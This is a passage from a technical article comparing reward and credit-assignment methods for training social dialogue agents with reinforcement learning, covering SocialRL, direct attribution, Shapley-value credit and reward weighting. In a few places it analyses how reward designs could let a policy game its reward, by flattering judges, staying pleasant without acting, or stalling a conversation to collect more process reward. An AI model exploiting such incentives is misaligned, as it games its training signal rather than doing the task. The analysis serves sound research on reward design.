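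Yu and colleagues tested whether combining dimensions helps merely because it makes rewards smoother. Their judge had rated each utterance's contribution on a 3-point scale, and they repeated the whole training with a 10-point scale, which also makes rewards smoother. The goal score fell from 6.74 to 6.44, so they concluded that smoother rewards alone did not explain the benefit.

This is weaker evidence about scales than it looks, because it concerns the credit given to single utterances, not the 0-to-10 score for the whole conversation. Yu and colleagues also don't state which method they used to divide the credit. It was most likely scaled attribution, which they use only as a baseline, because the 6.74 is identical to their result for that method with a goal-only reward. Scaled attribution requires the utterances' shares of the credit to add up to 1. Their final method, direct attribution,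 has no such constraint and reached 7.21 with the same reward.

The imitation-trained model had already scored 6.76 before any reinforcement learning. If the match is right, training with the coarse scale did not improve the model and training with the fine scale made it worse, so it is hard to tell from this setting which scale is better for training.

Scaled attribution would also blur the difference between the scales. Suppose four utterances get ratings of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each utterance's share is its rating divided by the total. The shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Another conversation will produce other fractions, so even a coarse scale gives fairly fine rewards. The experiment would be worth repeating with direct attribution, where the judge's rating isn't divided by anything that varies between conversations.

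### When two replies face different tests

Generated criteria are useful because they can be specific. A fixed criterion such as "the reply advances the goal" leaves the judge to work out most of what to look for, whereas a generated criterion about a timer specifies it. But in SocialRL, the judge sees the reply before it writes the criteria, so it may score two replies to the same turn against different criteria.

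Suppose Ethan says, "Thanks, Ben. Everyone's been waiting a while, so quicker turns would really help," instead of suggesting a timer. On the three criteria in the table above, this reply would score 0.33, because it mentions the group but proposes nothing concrete. But a judge choosing criteria with this reply in view might check whether Ethan raises the group's need, connects it to the slow turns, and avoids blaming Benjamin. He does all three, so the reply would score 1, higher than the 0.67 for suggesting a timer.

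Let P(A, C) be the share of criteria C that reply A passes, let A be the timer and B the other reply, and let C_A and C_B be the criteria the judge writes for each. The difference between their scores splits into two parts:

$$P(A,C_A)-P(B,C_B)=\big[P(A,C_A)-P(B,C_A)\big]+\big[P(B,C_A)-P(B,C_B)\big]$$

The first bracket compares two replies on the same test, which is the comparison a developer wants. It equals +0.33, in favour of the timer. The second bracket compares the same reply on two tests and equals −0.67. The total is −0.33, so changing the test reversed the ranking.

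How much this harms training depends on whether the second bracketed term is random. If the judge's criteria are sometimes slightly too hard and sometimes slightly too easy, the errors largely average out over thousands of utterances, and training is noisier but still moves in the right direction. PPO also compares each reply with a predicted value rather than with one rival reply, so a single unlucky set of criteria rarely has much effect.

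A systematic bias would be worse. A judge may tend to write criteria that describe what the reply already does, and then pass it. Scores would bunch near 1, and a reply that avoided the difficult part of the task might never be tested on it. For Ethan, the difficult part is making the awkward request, and if a friendly reply left it out, the judge might test only for friendliness. The reward would then favour being pleasant without acting, which the training was supposed to correct.

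Any such tilt did not make the criteria useless. When its partner was GPT-5.5, Wang and colleagues' model achieved its goal in 63.3% of conversations with the process rewards and 53.2% without them. That is good evidence that scoring single utterances with generated criteria is better than not scoring them, but Wang and colleagues didn't try fixed criteria, so it doesn't show that generated ones are better than those.

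The natural fix is to have the judge write the criteria from the scenario and the dialogue so far, before it sees the reply, and then apply the same set to every candidate. This takes an extra call, and few replies in SocialRL's training would share a set, because sampled conversations soon diverge. Criteria written in advance also can't cover every mistake. If Ethan falsely claimed that the rules of the game impose a time limit, only a standing criterion about false statements would be likely to catch it.

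## From a conversation's score to a trained policy

A judge can score utterances one at a time, as in SocialRL, or score the finished conversation. A score for the whole conversation gives little information about individual utterances until it is divided among them, a step called attribution.

### Why the whole score is a poor teacher

Suppose Ethan speaks ten times during the board game and the judge gives him 9 out of 10 for achieving his goal. If training rewards every utterance with that 9, his proposal to use a timer, which settled the matter, gets the same reward as a "Got it!" near the end.

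The difference would still emerge given enough conversations, because timer proposals turn up more often in good conversations than in bad ones, but it would emerge slowly. As a simplification, if we treat the score as the sum of ten unrelated contributions, one per utterance, each with variance σ², then for any one utterance the other nine contributions are noise. Their combined variance is 9σ², nine times the variance of that utterance's own contribution.

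Wang and colleagues trained one version of SocialRL on outcomes alone, without process rewards. It reached its goal in 53.2% of conversations with GPT-5.5, barely more than the untrained model's 52.5%, although a much longer training run might have done better.

### Four ways to divide a score

Yu and colleagues calculate the reward for utterance *t* as

$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

where *G* is the episode's score and *A* is the utterance's attribution, a number from 0 to 1. They get it by dividing GPT-4o's 0-to-3 rating of the utterance by 3.

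They call this direct attribution and compare it with three other schemes. Uniform attribution gives every utterance the full score. Singular attribution gives the full score to the most critical utterance and nothing to the rest. Scaled attribution divides each attribution by the sum of all attributions, so the rewards add up to the score. In an invented conversation with a score of 9, Ethan thanks Benjamin for noticing the delay (attribution 1/3), proposes a timer (1) and says goodnight (0).

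| Scheme | Thanks | Timer | Goodnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Singular | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Scaled | 2.25 | 6.75 | 0 |
| Direct | 3 | 9 | 0 |

(The paper's appendix defines uniform attribution differently, dividing the score by the number of utterances. That would give 3, 3 and 3, which still doesn't distinguish the timer from the goodnight.)

Yu and colleagues trained a model with each scheme, using only the goal score as the reward. An imitation-trained model played the partner, and GPT-4o was the judge.

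| Training | Goal, 14 hard scenarios | Goal, all 90 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 | 7.80 |
| Uniform | 5.61 | 6.76 |
| Singular | 6.64 | 7.72 |
| Scaled | 6.74 | 7.97 |
| Direct | 7.21 | 8.11 |

On the hard scenarios, only direct attribution improved on imitation. Uniform attribution made the model much worse. The 0.1 gap between singular and scaled attribution could easily be noise, because Yu and colleagues report both 7.17 and 7.39 for what seems to be the same final model with the same partner, judge and scenarios. Direct attribution's lead of 0.47 over scaled is more convincing.

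Yu and colleagues explain that lead by the greater freedom direct attribution gives the judge. A more specific explanation is that scaled attribution gives an utterance less reward when other utterances also mattered. If Ethan's timer proposal and two of his other utterances were all crucial to a score of 9, each earns 3. If everything else he said was useless, the proposal earns 9. Under direct attribution, the proposal earns 9 in both cases.

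The drawback is that direct rewards no longer add up to the score; in the example, they total 12. This does no harm when the policy is trained on each utterance separately, as it is here, but a method that summed the rewards over a conversation would give an agent a reason to prolong it.

Singular attribution has a worse problem: it can reward the utterance that made a conversation fail. Its prompt is to pick the utterance with the greatest impact, "whether it is bad or good", so in a conversation that scored 2, the insult that ruined it would earn 2 and every harmless remark would earn 0. Direct attribution partly avoids this because its instructions for the goal dimension call for low ratings for utterances that draw a negative or neutral response, but an insult still never earns less than a harmless remark such as "goodnight".

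Yu and colleagues also tested the reward models more directly, without reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained model generated several candidate replies at each turn, and a reward model picked the best one. With goal-only rewards, scaled attribution scored highest on the hard scenarios (7.20), followed by singular (7.07), direct (6.97) and uniform (6.79). The differences are small, but the test does not support the idea that direct attribution produces the best reward model. Its advantage may appear only when the policy is trained against the reward for a long time.

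### Labels made with hindsight

The judge rates the utterances after reading the whole conversation. During policy training, however, a new reply must be given a reward before the conversation continues. Yu and colleagues therefore use the judge's ratings as labels to train a separate reward model, whose only inputs are the dialogue so far and the new reply.

The reward model starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as the policy, and learns to minimise the squared error between its output and the label:

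$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(s_t,a_t)-r_t)^2\big]$$

Here *s* is the dialogue so far, *a* is the reply, and *r* is the label. A reward model fitted well with squared error predicts how much a reply will contribute on average, over the ways the conversation might continue. Suppose a proposal to use a timer gets a label of 9 when the partner is easygoing and 3 when the partner is touchy. If both kinds of partner are equally common and nothing said earlier reveals which kind this one is, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 6, the average.

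To test whether hindsight matters, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with labels from a judge that saw only the dialogue up to the utterance being labeled. The goal score on the hard scenarios was 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 from imitation alone. With hindsight labels it was 7.81, and this gap of 1.12 is one of the largest effects in the paper. The 7.81 is higher than the 7.21 in the table because the final method also rewards relationship and knowledge.

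This works even though the reward model has no more information about a given reply than the judge without hindsight had, because the reward model was fitted to labels that reflect what similar remarks achieved. The judge without hindsight has to guess what a remark will achieve, and probably favours remarks that sound constructive. The quality of the labelling model seems to matter less, since the labels still correlated with one another at above 0.7 when Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with weaker models.

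Rating in hindsight can confuse luck with skill. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that existing methods, including those that reweight rewards in hindsight, often fail to separate an agent's skill from randomness in its environment. If an easygoing partner agrees to a clumsy demand, the judge sees the agreement and rates the demand highly. Averaging over many similar cases would correct this, but long conversations rarely repeat, so the reward model has few such cases. Yu and colleagues also list 60 passes over the training data, enough for the model to memorise some labels inflated by luck instead of averaging them out.

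The labels also come from conversations that GPT-4o had with itself in 100 scenarios. The reward model therefore learns how valuable a reply is when GPT-4o handles the rest of the conversation. An ambitious opening offer may be much less valuable to a 7-billion-parameter model that gives in at the first objection than to a negotiator who can defend it.

### One output or several

Yu and colleagues average the judge's labels for goal, relationship and knowledge before training their reward model, so it outputs a single number even though they call it multi-dimensional.

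The alternative is a reward model that outputs a separate score for each dimension, and the scores are combined later. SocialRL does something similar with a prompted judge, whose six scores stay separate until the system weights them for the current turn.

Merging early costs less than one might expect. For fixed weights, the average of the expected labels equals the expected value of their average:

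$$\tfrac13\big(\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{goal}}]+\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{rel}}]+\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{know}}]\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac13(r_{\text{goal}}+r_{\text{rel}}+r_{\text{know}})\big]$$

If both kinds of model fit their labels perfectly, they give the policy the same reward, so early merging doesn't by itself make the trained policy worse.

A reward model trained on a fixed average of the dimensions outputs a single score, so a developer can't tell from it whether the policy is becoming pushy or ingratiating. Changing the weights means retraining the reward model, which took Yu and colleagues about five hours on four GPUs, although they can reuse the labels. The model also can't use weights that shift during a conversation, as SocialRL's do.

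Separate outputs can still hide trade-offs between dimensions. Suppose a risky joke is equally likely to win the deal and offend the partner (9 for goal, 0 for relationship) or to lose the deal and charm the partner (0 and 9). The two outputs would both predict 4.5, which looks like a decent result on both dimensions, even though the joke never does well on both. A designer who wants to reward only joint success, say by taking the lower of the two labels, would have to do that before training the reward model, so that the joke is labeled 0 whichever way it turns out.

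### Replaying the conversation without an utterance

In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that a prompted judge isn't guaranteed to divide credit fairly, and that it rates an utterance by what it has already done rather than by what it makes possible later. They replace the judge's ratings with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member receives the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled.

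Here the members are the agent's utterances. To find out what a set of utterances is worth, Feng and colleagues rebuild the conversation with only those utterances and the partner's replies to them. Two language models then continue it to the end, a judge scores the result on SOTOPIA's dimensions, and the value is the average over two such continuations. The credit for utterance *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

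where *N* is the set of all *n* utterances, *S* is a set without utterance *i*, and *v* is the value of a set. The bracket is what the utterance adds to *S*, and the fraction makes every order count equally.

With two utterances the calculation is short. Let Ethan mention that the group is waiting and also propose a timer, with these invented values:

| Utterances kept | Value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
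| Group's need only | 4 |
| Timer only | 6 |
| Both | 9 |

Mentioning the group adds 2 if it comes first (from 2 to 4) and 3 if the timer is already there (from 6 to 9), so its credit is the average, 2.5. The timer adds 4 or 5, so its credit is 4.5. The two credits add up to 7, the difference between the score with both and the score with neither.

The number of simulated conversations needed doubles with each added utterance. Ten utterances have 1,024 subsets, so two continuations of each would take 2,048 simulated conversations to label one real one. Feng and colleagues therefore sample at most 200 subsets and estimate the credits by weighted regression, with the most weight on very small and very large subsets. For ten utterances, a subset of one gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. This method still needs up to 400 simulated conversations for each labelled one, whereas Yu and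 colleagues need one call to a judge per dimension.

The method loses some of its theoretical appeal when it is used to train a policy. Feng and colleagues rescale the credits to a range of 0 to 10 before fitting a reward model to them, so the rewards no longer add up to the value of the conversation. The rebuilt conversations can also be strange. If one keeps "Deal. Ninety seconds" without Ethan's timer proposal and Benjamin's answer, the continuation starts from a deal that nobody offered.

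The difference between looking back and looking forward is also only one of degree. Yu and colleagues assign labels by looking back, but the reward model fitted to those labels predicts an average over possible futures. Feng and colleagues calculate a similar average by simulation before training the reward model. Their estimate could well be more accurate, since it doesn't depend on one actual ending.

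The results don't settle the matter. With GPT-4o as the partner on the hard scenarios, Feng and colleagues report a goal score of 7.18 for their model, SAVOIR, and 6.68 for Yu and colleagues' method. They call this a 7.5% improvement over the strongest baseline, but another baseline in their table scores 6.87, which would make the improvement 4.5%. More importantly, Yu and colleagues report 7.17 for their own model in this setting, which is practically the same as SAVOIR's score.

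A second comparison seems to use the wrong figures. Feng and colleagues list a self-play goal score of 7.80 and an overall mean of 3.55 for Yu and colleagues' method on all 90 scenarios, but Yu and colleagues report those figures for imitation alone. For their full method they report 8.57 and 3.94, higher than SAVOIR's 8.43 and 3.85. The settings differ slightly, because Yu and colleagues used the imitation-trained model as the partner instead of a copy of the fully trained one. Even so, the published numbers don't show that Shapley values beat a prompted judge.

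### Dividing a person's rating

Before prompted judges became the usual choice, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to divide a real participant's rating. Their method, GELI, described in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit Multimodal Feedback*, used 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt.

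GELI trains a small language model to give each utterance a reward, so that the rewards in a conversation add up to the participant's rating. Many sets of rewards could add up to the same rating, so the training also uses video of the listener. A classifier checks whether the listener's face shows a positive emotion in response to an utterance, and the training pushes that utterance's reward towards 1 if it does and towards 0 if it doesn't. The trained reward model reads only text, so it can be used without video.

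The two aims, predicting a conversation's rating and rewarding utterances that draw positive expressions, conflict. A model trained only on faces predicted ratings with a mean squared error of 1,546, far worse than the 245 from always guessing the average rating. GELI's error was 177, almost as low as the 172 of a model that ignored faces. GELI also gave utterances that drew a positive expression 0.063 more reward on average than other utterances, compared with 0.007 for the model that ignored faces.

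An error of 177 is still large. Predictions typically missed by 13.3 points, compared with 15.7 for guessing the average, so most of the variation in how much people enjoyed a conversation remained unexplained. A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025), used a pretrained language model to divide the score and reported a much lower error.

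GELI's main advantage is that its rating comes from someone who was in the conversation. For negotiation or persuasion, however, it measures at best part of what matters. A smile shows that the listener liked a remark, but not that the speaker got any closer to a deal, and a friend who needs to hear something unwelcome may not smile when told it.

### How a later outcome reaches an earlier utterance

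SocialRL doesn't divide a score. Its judge works without hindsight, and the outcome reward arrives only with the last utterance. Yu and colleagues had no success with labels made without hindsight, but SocialRL's approach works, probably because its training algorithm brings in the later outcome.

Yu and colleagues split conversations into single turns and train the policy on them with GRPO. For each turn, the policy generates 16 alternative replies to the same dialogue. The reward model scores them, and GRPO compares each score with the group's average. The conversation never continues from any of these replies, so the policy learns about later consequences only through the reward model's predictions.

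Wang and colleagues use PPO on whole conversations. The policy talks to its partner until the end, and the algorithm uses the predictions of PPO's second network, the value network, to calculate how much better or worse things look after each turn:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

*V* is the value network's prediction, and γ, set to 0.95, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 before Ethan proposes a timer and 0.9 once Benjamin has accepted it. Without the process reward, δ is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.5, or about 0.36. If the next few turns are banter and the prediction stays at 0.9, δ is about −0.05 for each. The timer proposal gets the credit even though the outcome reward is still several turns away.

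An utterance also receives part of the credit for later changes, discounted by a factor of about 0.9 per turn. This helps reward remarks that take several turns to have an effect. If Ethan's early joke puts Benjamin in a mood to accept the timer three turns later, the joke gets some credit for the acceptance. Everything else Ethan said in between also gets some credit, whether or not it helped.

In effect, the value network does the same job as Yu and colleagues' attribution judge. It has the advantage of learning from the policy's own conversations, so it values an ambitious offer by the results this particular model gets from it. But it starts with no information about which moments matter, and poor predictions lead to poor credit assignment.

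GRPO can also train on whole conversations, but Wang and colleagues argue that it does this badly. Conversations that start from the same scenario soon diverge. By the sixth turn, Benjamin may be cheerful in one and sulking in another, but GRPO compares both with the same group average. Suppose the expected further reward is 1.5 in the cheerful conversation and 0.5 in the sulking one, and the group average is 1. If Ethan improves the sulking Benjamin's mood enough to earn 0.8, PPO gives him +0.3 because he exceeded the expected 0.5. GRPO gives him −0.2 (before rescaling), but gives +0.5 to a routine remark that earns the expected 1.5 from the cheerful Benjamin.

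These errors cancel out over many samples, since a poor reply to the sulking Benjamin gets an even lower number, but they make each update noisier. Wang and colleagues derive the extra variance as approximately

$$\Delta=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\Big[\|U_m\|^2\big(V(s_{m-1})-\mu_0D_m\big)^2\Big]$$

where *U* is the gradient for the utterance at turn *m*, *V* is the reward that can really be expected at that point, and μ₀*D* is GRPO's average for the remaining turns. The extra variance is zero only if every conversation is going equally well at a given turn. The derivation assumes an accurate value network, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently bad one would reverse the result.

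Their experiment agrees with the theory. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on whole conversations with the same reward, once with GRPO and once with PPO. The table shows the results against GPT-5.5, along with those of other training methods.

| Training | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Whole conversations, PPO, outcome reward only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Whole conversations, GRPO, full reward | 53.4% | 0.436 |
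| Single turns, GRPO, Yu and colleagues' method | 60.5% | 0.394 |
| Whole conversations, PPO, full reward | 63.3% | 0.516 |

PPO beat GRPO by 9.9 percentage points on goal and 0.080 on relationship. Only the algorithm changed, so this is good evidence that PPO works better than GRPO on whole conversations, at least with this reward.

GRPO's weaker result on whole conversations is not evidence against training on single turns. The argument about diverging conversations doesn't apply to Yu and colleagues' version of GRPO, because all 16 replies in a group continue the same conversation from the same point. When Wang and colleagues re-implemented that method, it reached 60.5%, well above GRPO on whole conversations and only 2.8 points below PPO. Its relationship score, however, was much lower than PPO's and also below the untrained model's. The method uses a different reward as well as a different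 algorithm, so the comparison can't show which of them made the difference.

The ranking also depends on the partner. On SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, PPO had a higher goal score than the single-turn method against GPT-5.5 (5.54 to 4.34). The single-turn method scored higher against an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of the four partners, both on the hard scenarios (6.92 to 6.34) and on the full set of 90. Planning several turns ahead may matter less when the other side gives in easily.

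## How the scores are combined into one reward

After attribution, an utterance has a separate score on each dimension, but the policy update needs a single number. The usual way to get one is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R=\sum_d w_d\,s_d$$

Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both combine the scores with a simple formula. The resulting reward also depends on the units of the scores, how reliably the judge distinguishes good from bad on each dimension, and whether higher scores can offset a very low one.

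### Rescaling can change the winner

Yu and colleagues first rescale each dimension so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, and then take the weighted average:

$$R_t=\frac1N\sum_d w_d\,\frac{s_{t,d}-\text{low}_d}{\text{high}_d-\text{low}_d}$$

Here *s* with subscripts *t* and *d* is the score of utterance *t* on dimension *d*, "low" and "high" are the lowest and highest scores on that dimension, and *N* is the number of dimensions. In a made-up example, three utterances have the following scores.

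| Utterance | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Raw sum | Rescaled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: presses for a deal | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.33 |
| B: offers a compromise | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.61 |
| C: asks what the partner needs | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.50 |

The raw sum ranks A first, but the rescaled mean ranks B first. B's goal score of 3 becomes 1/3, its relationship score becomes 1 because it is the highest of the three, and its knowledge score becomes 1/2. The average of these rescaled scores is 0.61.

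Rescaling itself weights the dimensions. It divides each dimension's scores by the gap between the highest and lowest, which is 9 for goal, 2 for relationship and 4 for knowledge. One point of relationship therefore counts four and a half times as much as one point of goal. A designer may want that ratio, but here it comes from the scores of these three utterances rather than from the designer's choice.

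Adding a fourth utterance can change the order of the other three. Suppose D is an insult that scores 0 on goal, −5 on relationship and 0 on knowledge. The relationship scores now span 8 points instead of 2, so the normalized difference between B and C on that dimension shrinks. C rises to 0.63 and overtakes B, which stays at 0.61. Dividing by the full length of each scale would avoid this. But all of SOTOPIA's scales span ten points, so the ranking would be the same as with the raw sum, with A first.

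It also matters which utterances supply the lowest and highest scores, and the formula leaves that open. If they all come from one conversation, the rescaling removes most of the information about how the conversation went. Under direct attribution, each score is the episode's score *G* times the utterance's attribution *A*. When *G* is positive, it cancels:

$$\frac{GA_t-GA_{\text{low}}}{GA_{\text{high}}-GA_{\text{low}}}=\frac{A_t-A_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}}-A_{\text{low}}}$$

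If the lowest and highest scores used for rescaling come from a single conversation, the best utterance in a conversation that scored 2 would earn as much as the best one in a conversation that scored 9. If they come from the whole training set, the rescaled scores still reflect the conversation's score, *G*. Yu and colleagues also write their final reward as a plain average of the three dimensions with no rescaling, so it is hard to tell from the formulas which reward the model was trained on.

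### Equal weights, unequal influence

Even when the designer has settled the units and gives every criterion the same weight, the criteria can still differ in how much they influence the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a judge that answers yes or no to each criterion. The judge's score *D* is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a confident yes gives a large positive score and a confident no gives a large negative one.

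They define the reward gain of criterion *k* as the difference between the judge's average score for responses that really meet the criterion (*Y* = 1) and for those that don't (*Y* = 0):

$$\Delta_k=\bar D_k^{\,(Y=1)}-\bar D_k^{\,(Y=0)}$$

Meeting a criterion raises the expected reward by its weight times its gain, so a criterion's influence depends on both. When Mistral-7B scored responses from a dataset that labels whether each response meets each criterion, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. With equal weights, a criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the average would affect the reward about two and a half times as much as one whose gain is one standard deviation below.

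In an invented example, the judge has high confidence in its score for whether Ethan uses Benjamin's name, which is easy to check, and lower confidence in its other scores.

| Criterion | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Benjamin's name | Not met: −3 | Met: 12 |
| Mentions that the group is waiting | Met: 3 | Not met: −3 |
| Suggests a concrete change | Met: 3 | Not met: −3 |
| Mean score | 1 | 2 |

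Reply 2 wins although it meets one criterion and Reply 1 meets two. Fan and colleagues split such a difference into three parts:

$$R_1-R_2=\underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta(S_1-S_2)}{K}}_{B}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{1k}-Y_{2k})}_{G}+E$$

*S* is the number of criteria a reply meets, *K* is the total number of criteria, and the bar marks the average gain. *B* is the lead Reply 1 would have if all gains were equal. *G* here is the effect of the unequal gains, not the episode score, and *E* is the judge's remaining error. In the example, the gains are 15, 6 and 6, and their average is 9. *B* is therefore 3, *G* is −4 and *E* is 0, which add up to the observed difference of −1.

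Dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, the obvious remedy, made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The share of groups in which the reward put every response in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on the other. This happened because a small gain often means the judge can barely tell whether a response meets the criterion, and dividing by a small number magnifies the judge's errors along with its signal. The same could happen when Yu and colleagues' formula stretches a dimension that hardly varies.

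Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. They sort all the scores in a group of responses and split them into a low cluster and a high cluster. Any score below the low cluster's median is raised to that median, and any score above the high cluster's median is lowered to that one. In the example, the medians are −3 and 3, so the 12 becomes 3. The mean scores are then 1 and −1, and Reply 1 wins. Clipping modestly increased the share of perfectly ordered groups, to 77.2% and 16.1% on the two datasets. It had a larger effect on training. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after GRPO with raw scores and 52.2 after GRPO with clipped scores, averaged over three training runs.

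Fan and colleagues didn't test social tasks, and SocialRL's judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts, but these verdicts have gains too. The gain for a quality is the pass rate among replies that have it minus the pass rate among replies that lack it. If a judge passes 95% of replies that advance the goal and 5% of those that don't, the gain is 0.9. If it passes 90% of warm replies and 60% of cold ones, the gain is 0.3. With equal weights, advancing the goal then has three times the influence of warmth. Choosing weights by importance can't fix this unless someone has measured the judge's gains. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the importance weights supplied with the dataset made the rankings worse than equal weights did in four of ten settings and better in four. Weights learned from labelled data improved the rankings in nine of the ten, but such data are expensive to collect.

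### Normalising each dimension within a group

After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO rescales again by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The standard approach is to do this to the combined reward, but a designer can instead do it to each dimension before adding them up.

If the three utterances above form a group, normalising their raw sums of 10, 8 and 6 gives +1.22 for A, 0 for B and −1.22 for C, so training pushes the policy towards A. Normalising each dimension first and then adding gives −1.11 for A, +0.96 for B and +0.16 for C, so training pushes the policy away from A.

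Separate normalisation also preserves the difference between winning on one dimension and winning on two, which the standard approach loses. In a group of two replies scored pass-or-fail on two dimensions, one reply might win on one dimension and tie on the other, or it might win on both. The standard approach gives normalised rewards of +1 and −1 in either case, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the larger margin. Normalising each dimension first gives +1 and −1 for the single win but +2 and −2 for the double win.

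This method has the same drawback as Yu and colleagues' rescaling, and the problem can be worse in a small group. If three replies have relationship scores of 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, the scores become −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. The difference of a tenth of a point is probably noise, but it affects the reward about as much as a difference of several points on the goal. The method also needs a separate score for every dimension during training, so it can't use Yu and colleagues' reward model.

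### Do the weights matter?

Yu and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the choice of weights matters. In their main text, they justify equal weights by reporting that the choice "has little impact on performance", but in their appendix they conclude from the same experiment that changing the weights consistently hurts performance. The table shows their results. Scores are for the 14 hard scenarios unless marked otherwise.

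| Weights (goal : knowledge : relationship) | Goal | Knowledge | Relationship | Goal, all 90 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 7.81 | 5.53 | 3.41 | 8.57 |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | 7.05 | 4.98 | 2.43 | 8.12 |
| 1 : 2 : 1 | 7.41 | 5.19 | 3.06 | 8.45 |
| 1 : 1 : 2 | 7.27 | 5.95 | 3.00 | 8.35 |
| 1 : 1 : 1, plus believability at 1 | 6.30 | 4.50 | 2.16 | 7.11 |

The appendix's description fits the numbers better, because doubling one weight lowers the goal score on the hard scenarios by 0.40 to 0.76, and the whole gain from reinforcement learning was only 1.05.

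But the pattern is odd enough to raise doubts about whether the weights caused it. Doubling a dimension's weight should improve that dimension, even if the others get worse. Here, doubling any dimension's weight lowered its score, and doubling the goal weight produced the lowest goal score of the three variants. The goal score also doesn't rise or fall steadily with the goal's share of the total weight. It is 7.81 when the share is a third, 7.05 when it is half, and 7.21 when only the goal is rewarded.

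A likely explanation is chance variation between training runs. Yu and colleagues report these scores without a spread across repeated runs, so a reader can't tell how much of the 0.76 is due to chance. The results don't show whether equal weights are best or whether the weights matter. Testing that would require several training runs with each set of weights.

The drop in goal score to 6.30 when believability is added is larger and harder to dismiss, because it leaves the model below its score of 6.76 before reinforcement learning. Even the believability score fell, from 9.01 to 8.78. Yu and colleagues suggest that believability has little to do with reaching the goal and interferes with the reward model. That can't be the full explanation, because a model trained on believability alone reached a goal score of 6.93.

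The labeling method may be part of the problem. Almost every conversation scores about 9 on believability, so the episode score hardly affects the label, which depends mostly on the judge's rating of how critical each utterance was to the agent's believability. That is a strange thing to rate when the agent was believable throughout, and the ratings may well be close to arbitrary. With equal weighting, they make up a quarter of the reward.

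### Weights that change during a conversation

Wang and colleagues report a clearer effect of the weights. They trained the same model with four weighting schemes and tested it with GPT-5.5 as the partner.

| Scheme | Weights on the six dimensions | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/6 each | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| Manual | Three preset lists, for early, middle and late turns | 60.4% | 0.487 |
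| Grid | One constant list, found by search | 60.9% | 0.468 |
| Stage-aware | Set by the judge at each turn | 63.3% | 0.516 |

In the stage-aware scheme, the judge receives a default set of weights, decides from the context whether the conversation is in its early, middle or late stage, and adjusts the weights for that turn. No dimension may get more than half the total weight. Its instructions put more weight on coherence, character and rapport early on, on goal advancement and strategy in the middle, and on a balance of closure and rapport at the end. Wang and colleagues base this on Robert Bales's studies of small groups and Mark Knapp's model of how relationships develop.

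They call the other three schemes fixed and conclude that adapting the weights works better than keeping them constant. However, the manual scheme also changes its weights by stage. Its weight for relational attunement falls from 0.30 early to 0.20 in the middle and 0.10 late, while the combined weight of the two goal dimensions rises from 0.20 to 0.55. This preset schedule did slightly worse on the goal than the best constant weights, so changing the weights by stage was not enough to improve goal success. The adaptive scheme's advantage seems to come either from setting weights for each particular turn or from the weights the judge assigns late in a conversation, when the manual scheme gives relational attunement little weight. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The adaptive scheme's 2.4-point lead over the grid scheme is larger than the variation between repeated tests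 of the same model, which is about half a point, but that doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

The size of the effect on a single utterance is easy to calculate. Suppose Ethan's "take your time" passes all criteria for relational attunement, persona consistency and contextual coherence, two of three for turn quality, and none for the two goal dimensions. With the manual weights it earns

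$$0.30+0.15+0.20+0.15\times\tfrac23=0.75$$

in the early stage, 0.57 in the middle and 0.42 in the late stage. In the stage-aware scheme, the judge chooses the stage and the weights with Ethan's reply in front of it. If it tends to treat a turn as early because the reply is small talk, the small talk earns nearly twice what it would have earned late. Setting the weights before showing the judge the reply would prevent this.

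SocialRL combines these process rewards with the outcome reward by giving every utterance 0.3 times its weighted score and adding the outcome reward to the last one. This rewards delay. Suppose Ethan can close the matter at turn six with an outcome reward of 1, and each of his utterances has a weighted score of 0.75. Closing at once earns 0.225 + 1, or about 1.2. Chatting until turn ten before closing earns about 1.8, even after the discount of 5% per turn. The limit on the number of turns limits the gain from stalling, and Wang and colleagues' results don't show that their model learned to stall. Subtracting a small penalty for each turn, or averaging the process rewards over the conversation, would remove the incentive.

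### When a high score hides a failure

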